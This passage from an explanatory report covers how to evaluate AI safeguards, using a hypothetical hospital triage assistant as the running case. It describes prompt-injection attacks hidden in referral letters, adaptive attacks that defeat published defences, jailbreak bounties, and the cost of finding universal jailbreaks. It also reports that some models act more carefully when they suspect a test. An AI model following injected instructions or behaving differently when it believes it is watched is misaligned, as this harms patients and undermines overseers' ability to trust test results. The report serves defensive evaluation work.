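Three hundred clean trials therefore leave a success rate of up to 1% possible. At that rate, the user of the scar preview had a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and the attacker with 400 letters has a chance of about 98%. The testers would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%, which is a strong reason to automate them.

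The same reasoning applies when a few attacks succeed. One success in n trials gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n, and two give about 6.3/n. If the hospital allows two unauthorised bookings in 400 letters, it accepts a true rate that could be as high as 1.6%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they seldom are in practice. If the testers wrote ten letters and sent each one 30 times under different patients' names, their 300 trials tested only ten ideas. If all ten failed, the upper bound on the share of such ideas that could still work is about 26% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for numbers this small). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns of this problem in large collections of attacks and reports that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct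 attacks as well as the number of trials.

The trials also need to resemble what a real attacker would do. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an outside firm's test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that replaces requests for user approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent and about 4% if only the scenarios were. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack aimed at this particular tool, and it succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

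Rehberger's result is consistent with the bound, which applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the firm's 72 scenarios. His came from a different source. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also suggests that results depend on which attacks are tested. PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in making this claim, but if the claim is right, anyone using another benchmark would have recorded a perfect score for a model that attackers can fool.

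### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to download a collection of known attacks and run them. This makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks worked on older models and the defence's developers have often trained it on the same attacks or similar ones.

An adaptive attack takes account of the particular defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had three automated kinds of attack and one human kind, and used the one they thought most likely to work against each defence. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500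 participants. The researchers kept to each defence's original test where they could and checked the successful attacks by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Five of them show how little the type of defence mattered:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% |
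| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens the input with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With a fixed set of attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign, so an assessor who saw only those figures would have passed all three.

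The main reservation about the study is that its attackers were unusually well equipped. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Attacks on the filters could also use the filter's confidence score, which a hospital has no reason to reveal. An attacker with fewer resources won't necessarily reach a 95% success rate. But the human participants, who had limited information and feedback, also broke every defence they faced. They succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% and the fixed attacks in none.

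Machines have since caught up with human attackers on at least one test. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models. On a copy of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut a price to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order, a task much like cancelling somebody else's appointment. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the hospital will have to hire people or rely on a weaker tool.

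Nasr and colleagues conclude that a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The assessor should therefore check how hard the testers tried. Useful evidence includes how many hours they spent, whether they knew how the defence worked, and whether they changed their approach after their first attacks failed.

Measuring resistance also requires deciding which attacks succeeded. Large tests often use another language model for this, but Nasr and colleagues found such judges unreliable because an input can fool them too. For the triage assistant, the testers can check the calendar instead.

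### Two public competitions

A public competition avoids one weakness of in-house testing, that colleagues tend to think alike. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models with indirect prompt injections in emails, documents and code. They tried to redirect the agent without its user noticing. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer.

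The participants made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% rate is about a ninth of the 4.7% that Gray Swan measured per attempt on the same model, probably because the attacks differed in quality. A competition counts even beginners' clumsy first tries, while Gray Swan's other test used attacks already known to be strong. Both rates are correct, but the lower one is a better measure of the threat from an average contestant than from the person the hospital should worry about.

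The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model anyone can download, but on none of the closed models. This is mildly good news for the hospital, because some of the attacks its attacker practises on a downloaded model will fail on the real assistant. The 95 attacks can't be used to estimate how many will fail, since the organisers released them because they failed on the closed models.

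In an earlier and larger contest, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. Direct prompt injections succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, and indirect ones 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to cancelling an appointment, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Those models are now old, and today's absolute rates are probably much lower. But if the gap persists, testing the triage assistant only through the chat window would miss the more dangerous type of attack.

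The paper also shows why an assessor should ask for the denominator of a success rate. The contest produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of all attempts, yet the average rate over all categories is 12.7%. The two figures must count different things, and a reader who saw only one of them in a sales brochure could not tell what it counted.

### What developers reported in autumn 2026

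Developers release each major model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model. Several cards now include results from prompt injection tests, and the software company will probably quote them when the hospital asks about security.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gives two sets of results. In OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red's automated attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct attacks. Gray Swan then tested Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier that year. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

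The summaries in Anthropic's autumn cards are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test without the extra safeguards used in production, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. For Mythos 5.1, also released in September, Anthropic claims its best result to date on the external benchmark.

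The most recent figures are for Opus 5, from July. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (thespacelab.tv, 2026) reports that the test used 1,130 attacks, with duplicates removed, across 28 scenarios. It also gives the results of a separate test in a web browser.

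| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, indirect attacks | Per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, direct attacks | Per query | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | Within 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios, no added safeguards | As reported | 3.7% |
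| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios, safeguards on | As reported | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic evidently reported results from different versions of Gray Swan's benchmark, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. The table therefore doesn't establish that Astra is four times as easy to fool as Opus 5. Scaling Astra's result by the ratio of Sol's two scores would put it at about 6%, still well above Opus 5's 2%. Opus 5 may well be harder to fool, but the scaling assumes that the version OpenAI reported is tougher on every model by the same factor, which nobody has shown.

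Comparisons within one card are more reliable. Astra and Sol faced the same 1,810 attacks, so the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% is probably a real improvement. But the attacks are a fixed set, and developers have had months to learn from the competitions that produced them. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did worse against an adaptive attacker. Its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 0.5% for one attempt. In a programming test against an adaptive attacker also built by Gray Swan, VentureBeat reports 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The tasks also differed, so the adaptive attacker may not account for the whole gap.

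The Decoder based the hopeful title of its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on the browser test, in which no attack succeeded. With 129 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. Even that rate would be very good. But the test covered Anthropic's own browser product with Anthropic's own safeguards, and the software company would get neither by connecting its triage assistant to the bare model.

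The exact model matters too. Astra scored 99.79%, but a minor news site reports a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, a related OpenAI model (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both figures come from the same test, attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeed nearly 14 times as often. If a supplier writes only "built on GPT-6", the hospital can't tell which of these models it is buying.

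Models also increasingly seem to notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than its other recent models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it thinks a letter is a test would look safer than it is, so the hospital's testers should use realistic letters, with a plausible consultant and an ordinary medical history.

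### The cost to honest users

As with the scar preview's filter, a resistance figure needs to be reported with a second figure, in this case the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes. Ideally, this share is measured both during an attack and without one.

For classifiers, the usual drawback of resistance to attacks is lower accuracy. Training the mole classifier to withstand altered photographs might reduce the number it sorts correctly from 920 in 1,000 to 870. The hospital would then misjudge 50 more honest patients per 1,000 in order to guard against patients who alter pictures of their own moles. Few people have a motive to do that, so the company should probably keep the more accurate version. More people would have a motive to deceive a classifier that screens insurance claims for fraud, so resistance would matter more there.

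When protecting a language model makes it less useful, the cause is usually a filter that stops harmless texts. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful injections they collected looked harmless out of context, and judged that the filters could not catch them without stopping many more innocent texts. Suppose the hospital receives 200 letters a day and its filter wrongly stops 2% of the honest ones, or about 1,460 a year. If ten malicious letters arrive in the same year and the filter catches nine, fewer than one alarm in 150 is real, and the nurse who checks the alarms will quite quickly start approving the stopped letters without checking them properly.

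Training a model to resist attacks does not always make it less useful. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks and found no loss of capability or increase in unnecessary refusals in its tests. This is the developer's own finding, and it covers general use. Referral letters are full of legitimate instructions ("please see urgently", "stop the tablets before the scan"), so a model trained to distrust instructions in documents could still do worse at a hospital than elsewhere. The testers can check this by running a few hundred real letters, with the names removed, through the assistant before and after each change to its defences.

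### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

Some engineers draw a more radical conclusion from these results. They argue that if nobody can make the model reliable, developers should assume an attacker will fool it and design the system to limit the damage. Even Anthropic treated a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

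The limits already proposed for the calendar reduce the expected damage from attacks, even though the model remains just as easy to fool. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 400 letters can expect four successes. If the assistant may cancel a whole day's clinic at once, with 40 patients each time, the attacker can cancel 160 appointments. If the assistant may make only one change per letter, and the affected patient must confirm it by text message, the same four successes produce four messages. Even if one patient in ten confirms by mistake, the expected loss is less than half an appointment.

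The limit has to be enforced by ordinary software outside the model, not by an instruction to the model. OpenAI's card describes tests of its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. But Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, from 4.3% without the policy to 4.5% with it. These tests measured the models' own mistakes. A written policy is even weaker against prompt injection, because the attacker is trying to make the model disregard its instructions.

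Microsoft's FIDES takes the stricter approach, using a technique called information-flow control. Such systems generally label each piece of data by its origin and keep the label attached as the data moves through the program. A fixed rule can then block certain actions whenever they depend on an untrusted source. At the hospital, the rule might be that nothing in an attachment can trigger a cancellation. The testers can check this rule much as they would check any other software, and the result doesn't depend on how cleverly the letter is worded.

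Strict limits also make the product less useful. If a consultant falls ill, a receptionist may want the assistant to move all 40 of his patients, but the rule meant to stop attackers would also block her request. The hospital could allow such bulk changes only through a separate screen for logged-in staff, which would cost money but prevent anything a patient uploads from triggering them.

Permissions also don't limit what the assistant writes. A hidden instruction can make it tell a woman with chest pain to rest and wait until Monday, even if the assistant has no access to the calendar. The hospital can reduce this risk by having separate software check her own message for emergency words and show the emergency number whatever the assistant replies. If the software doesn't recognise the emergency, her safety still depends on how well the model resists the hidden instruction and whether a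 nurse reads the reply in time.

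## Measuring safeguards against misuse

Misuse is harder to score than an attack by an outsider. When a stranger hides an instruction in a referral letter, testers can check the calendar to see whether the hospital's triage assistant followed it. But a patient who coaxes the assistant into discussing sedatives gets only text, and somebody has to judge whether that text would help a poisoner. The hospital can't simply keep him out, because he has a valid account. It relies on safeguards, so an assessor needs to know how much effort it takes to get past them.

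Experts have no agreed method for judging safeguards or comparing them between models, as GovAI points out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, calls the existing tests a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers the most usable procedure so far.

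### Five steps from a rule to a decision

A hospital can follow AISI's procedure, although AISI wrote it for developers of the most advanced models. In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Most companies already have a usage policy, and AISI suggests turning the policy's rules into requirements. For example, the rule "Users may not use the assistant to hurt anyone" can become the requirement "The safeguards must prevent users from getting the assistant's help to hurt anyone." A tester can try to disprove the requirement because it is a claim about the system, whereas no test of the assistant could disprove a rule for users. The requirement should also name the kinds of people the developer has in mind and state any assumptions about them.

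The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards. AISI sorts them into three kinds:

- **System safeguards** stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Training the model to refuse is one, and a filter on its answers is another.
- **Access safeguards** keep some people away from the system altogether, for example through identity checks or bans.
- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the other two kinds working. Somebody has to read reports of new jailbreaks and see that the company fixes the flaws.

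Access safeguards are already common for the riskiest abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want their models' advanced capabilities, according to the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Maintenance is the easiest safeguard to forget, because a product works well without it on launch day.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, testing them together and, where useful, one at a time. AISI wants outsiders either to collect this evidence or to review it. In the fourth step, the developer plans how to repeat the assessment regularly, since people keep inventing jailbreaks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. A developer with excellent test results but no plan to repeat the tests should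 therefore not yet decide that the safeguards are good enough.

### Fixed sets of harmful requests

The easiest way to test safeguards is to send the system a prepared list of harmful requests and count those it answers but should have refused. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has built a public test of this kind, the AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. It first grades a system on harmful requests in plain words, then repeats the test with publicly known jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the Resilience Gap and reports it overall and for each type of hazard. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested did worse with jailbreaks than without them.

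The gap between a model's safety scores with and without an attack can mislead a buyer who doesn't also see the score under attack. Suppose one model answers 98% of plain harmful requests safely and 88% under attack, while another falls from 70% to 65%. The second model has the smaller gap, but under attack it gives harmful answers nearly three times as often (35% against 12%).

This benchmark won't help the hospital choose a model yet. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, it was still labelled a draft, version 0.5, in June 2026 and covers only English, with or without pictures. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for text but doesn't name the systems. Three of them earned "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent". "Very Good" means only that a system did somewhat better than a reference system, so the grade depends on how good the reference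 is.

Developers can prepare for the attacks in a fixed set once they have seen them, as with prompt injection. Fixed sets also tend to consist of single messages, but a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually over 20 of them. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, counts AILuminate among the widely used benchmarks that test one message at a time. Passing a fixed set is therefore weak evidence of safety. Anybody with a search engine can find the same jailbreaks, though, so a failure is strong evidence of danger.

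### Paying strangers to break the safeguards

A bug bounty offers outsiders money for finding flaws. Anthropic used one to test its constitutional classifiers, which are separate language models that read conversations and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the original design, one classifier read the user's question, and another read the answer as it appeared and could stop it mid-sentence.

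*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for a universal jailbreak, defined as one approach that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. The researchers chose this target because someone making a chemical or biological weapon needs many correct answers in a row, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong.

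Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a safeguarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, with a prize of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". Nobody found a single approach that got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

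Participants still got some harmful answers. This may not matter much for a weapon that takes dozens of steps, but one answer is enough for the sedative question, so the absence of a universal jailbreak gives the hospital little reassurance.

One report looked like a winner until Anthropic traced it to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, before the text stopped. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this, so testers should attack the finished product as well as its parts.

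The prototype that withstood the bounty refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a more usable version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on the later version, so the two results can't be combined as evidence about a single system.

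In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to get a system protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Participants had advantages that a real criminal would lack, since an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

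An assessor can use the hours testers spend looking for jailbreaks to estimate roughly how much effort it takes to find one. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and find none in H hours, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound of about H/3 hours on the average time needed to find one. For example, 3,000 hours without a jailbreak would give a lower bound of about 1,000 hours.

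The main flaw in this measure is that it gives beginners' efforts the same weight as experts', as the prompt injection competitions do. The best attackers may not take part for $15,000, and someone who intends to use a jailbreak has no reason to report it.

### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that the original classifiers missed conversations in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. This took 50% more compute to run, so they added a less demanding first check that forwards only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because it reuses the model's own calculations, and it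 passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

The table gives the results. A flaw is high-risk if it lets an attacker get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

| Version | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
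|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, and no single attack produced answers to all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that this version requires about 1% more computing.

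The drop from 18.7 flaws per million attempts to 5.1 is inconclusive because the lower figure reflects a single flaw found in 198,000 attempts. At the original rate, testers would have expected 3.7 flaws in that many attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer versions are stronger evidence, with eight flaws in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000 for the original. This is probably a real improvement, though the testers' questions and rewards also changed over the same period.

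Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, relative to the 2025 version's 0.38 percentage points. The drop is only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when the baseline is the original design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own comparison. The reduction in computing is much harder to dispute.

Other attackers were a tougher test than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

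A jailbroken model's answer may not be useful, because some jailbreaks distort the request so much that the model reasons worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Testers will therefore overstate the danger if they count every answer as a success, but they will understate it if they assume that jailbroken answers are always poor, since the model kept about two-thirds of its score under the first jailbreak.

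### Effort in hours and dollars

If skilled people can eventually break every system, how long they take matters more than whether a system passes or fails. AISI uses this measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By then, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. They needed ten minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak that made one leading system answer requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, they had to invent a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

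AISI reports seven hours of expert work, compared with thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties. AISI doesn't name its two systems, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. But the contrast suggests that a few hours of work by the right people can reveal more than a summer of work by a crowd. The result depends heavily on which experts a developer hires, though, and a different team might need two hours or 20.

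Safeguards have also improved unevenly. AISI found that basic jailbreaks still work on some recent systems, and that the same system is often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. Systems comply with some harmful requests even without a jailbreak. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models in a public competition, and AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

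For the hospital, the main concern is that protection varies by subject. Anthropic built its classifiers to block help with weapons, and Sharma and colleagues' constitution includes "listing common medications" among its examples of permitted content. Someone who asks how to drug a drink may never trigger such a classifier, even if it has withstood many hours of testing.

AISI had not posted a second edition of the trends report on its blog by mid-November 2026, but FAR.AI, a Californian research non-profit, had published a similar comparison in July. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's researchers wrote software that recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and estimated how much money an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak as universal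 if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyber-attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

A price is easier to use than a success rate because an assessor can compare it with the attacker's resources. Someone who wants to drug an acquaintance might well spend $58 but probably not $14,000. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The researchers also held some attacks back. A high price therefore means only that this software failed, and somebody with a better idea might succeed for much less.

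In reporting its results, AISI also cautions that a model that complies with harmful requests may give wrong answers, or answers that a beginner can't use. Effort figures measure how hard it is to get the model to comply, so the assessor still has to judge separately how much harm its answers could do.

### What it costs to refuse a defender

A safeguard that refused every request would score perfectly on every test described so far. Testers therefore also have to count wrongful refusals, as with the filters on photographs and referral letters. In some fields, these refusals make people less safe.

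Someone who asks how attackers exploit a particular memory error may be planning a break-in or repairing the affected program. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 paper by the security firm Irregular, points out that attackers and defenders use the same basic tools and often differ only in their intentions. If a model refuses both, the defender may take longer to fix the flaw, while the attacker can disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

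Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests about hacking a month, 100 of them from criminals. Its filter refuses 90% of the criminals' requests and 10% of everybody else's, which comes to 90 criminal requests and 990 honest ones. A stricter filter might catch a few more criminals but also refuse hundreds more requests from the people trying to stop them.

Irregular argues that the provider can do more than allow or refuse a request. It can also monitor the user in either case, or allow the request only after the user has proved who they are. The choice can depend on how harmful the request looks, how advanced it is, and what the user has done before. A request for code that exploits a flaw published yesterday deserves more suspicion than one about a flaw from years ago, because few people have repaired the new flaw yet.

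Identity checks can reduce wrongful refusals. If verified security firms send 80% of the honest requests, and the provider lets those through but monitors them, wrongful refusals fall from 990 to 198 a month. The filter still catches the 90 criminal requests, unless some of the criminals pass the identity check.

To measure wrongful refusal, testers need legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones, written by people who do the work. An average over all traffic understates how often such requests are refused. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% would mean about 37 refusals a year among the hospital's 73,000 messages, but most of Anthropic's users never mention chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A chemistry teacher will therefore be refused far more often than the average user. AISI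 notes that misuse may be easier to block without obstructing legitimate users when few legitimate requests resemble it. A filter for cyber-attacks is therefore likely to block more legitimate requests than a filter for nerve gas.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account checks and remove its trained refusals. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls this "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

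Developers of such models have therefore looked for safeguards inside the weights. One candidate is filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material and cannot reveal it if someone removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models by removing text on dual-use biology. *Deep Ignorance*, their paper, reports that the filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning (further training meant to restore the missing knowledge) on 300 million tokens.

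*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an AISI study of October 2026, was less encouraging about a different kind of model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data for ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tested how well the models filled in hidden parts of a protein, predicted the effects of mutations, and identified which parts far apart in the sequence touch when the protein folds.

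Filtering virus families out of the training data worked as intended at first. The models became meaningfully worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, and stayed nearly as good on other proteins. Strict filtering also worked better in larger models. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing families restored the lost performance, and this took only about $80 of computing time even for the largest models.

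The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A protein model may need to relearn only the patterns of a few virus families, while a language model has to relearn a whole body of knowledge from text. Maiwald and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the relevant sequences. However, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning can quickly recover filtered knowledge in some cases.

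These results suggest that testers of downloadable models should try to restore the dangerous ability and report how much money, data and skill this took. Testing whether the model refuses is nearly pointless when users can remove the refusals. Most biological models have no safeguards to test yet. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, found safeguards in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models.

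The $80 buys only a better prediction about proteins, not a weapon. Guerra stresses that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. She recommends obstacles at every stage, such as having companies that make custom DNA screen their customers' orders.

Even if the hospital's product is built on a downloadable model, as it may well be, the software company's filters and the hospital's account checks still apply to patients, because they can reach the assistant only through the hospital's website. No safeguard on the assistant would stop a poisoner who can run the model at home, because he does not need the assistant.

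### A requirement for the sedative question

The triage assistant can now get a proper requirement for the misuse that most depends on its refusals, a user who wants to drug someone's drink. The usage policy presumably forbids this already. Turned into a requirement, the rule might read:

*The safeguards must prevent a patient with one valid account, who has read about jailbreaks online but has no special technical skill, from getting even one answer that would help him drug another person unnoticed. This assumes that each account belongs to an identified patient and that he can reach the assistant only through the hospital's website.*

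Under "even one answer", a single answer counts as failure, even without a universal jailbreak. Limiting the attacker to "one valid account" makes the test practical. If the hospital instead allowed him eight hours of unlimited attempts and wanted his chance of success below 5%, testers would need about 470 hours without a single success to support that claim, by the same constant-rate arithmetic. The scar preview's lock after three refused requests would leave the attacker far less time, provided a patient can't open a second account.

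The plan then needs a safeguard of each kind. For the system, the software company trains the assistant never to give doses and to pass every question about medicines to a pharmacist. It also adds a filter that checks the assistant's replies. For access, the hospital ties accounts to patient records and applies the three-refusal lock. For maintenance, a pharmacist reads the blocked conversations every week and reports anything new to the company.

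Four pieces of evidence would support the requirement:

| Evidence | What the testers do | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Send 20 questions written by a pharmacist, each in plain words and in nine publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answer in 200 requests |
| Expert red-teaming | Use 100 fresh accounts, with a different approach on each, until the account locks or they run out of ideas | No harmful answer from any account |
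| Legitimate questions | Send 300 real questions about medicines, with names removed | At most three fail to reach a pharmacist, and no account locks |
| Supplier's records | Ask the company which subjects its filter covers and how it tested them | Drugging is on the list, with results |

If the testers fail with all 100 accounts, the hospital can estimate an attacker's chance of success at no more than about 3% per account, provided that real attackers resemble the testers. A pharmacist from outside the project should judge whether each answer would help a poisoner more than the package leaflet does. The testers should also send some of the requests with the filter switched off. If the model answers half of them, the hospital will know that its protection depends almost entirely on the filter.

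The legitimate questions in a misuse test should include some that sound alarming. A woman whose mother can't swallow tablets may ask whether she can crush a sedative and stir it into orange juice. A poisoner could send nearly the same message, and the assistant can't tell which of them is writing. It doesn't need to, because it can refer both to a pharmacist without giving either a dose. The daughter then gets a careful answer from someone who can look up her mother's prescription, while the poisoner would have to explain his request to a professional.

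## Turning test results into a decision

After testing, the hospital must use the results to decide whether patients may use its hypothetical triage assistant. None of the 300 letters with hidden instructions changed a booking, but the true success rate of such letters could still be as high as 1%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what a single successful letter can do.

The hospital can pass the assistant, fail it, or pass it with limits. A limit is a condition of use, such as allowing the assistant to book appointments but never cancel them. It counts only if software or staff enforce it and the testers have tried to get around it.

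### Three rules for deciding

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as no more than two unauthorised bookings in 400 letters. Two people who read the same test report will reach the same verdict, and a persuasive salesman can't change it. But the threshold doesn't reflect how much harm each booking does, so a limit that is generous when each one wastes a slot is reckless when each one delays somebody's chemotherapy.

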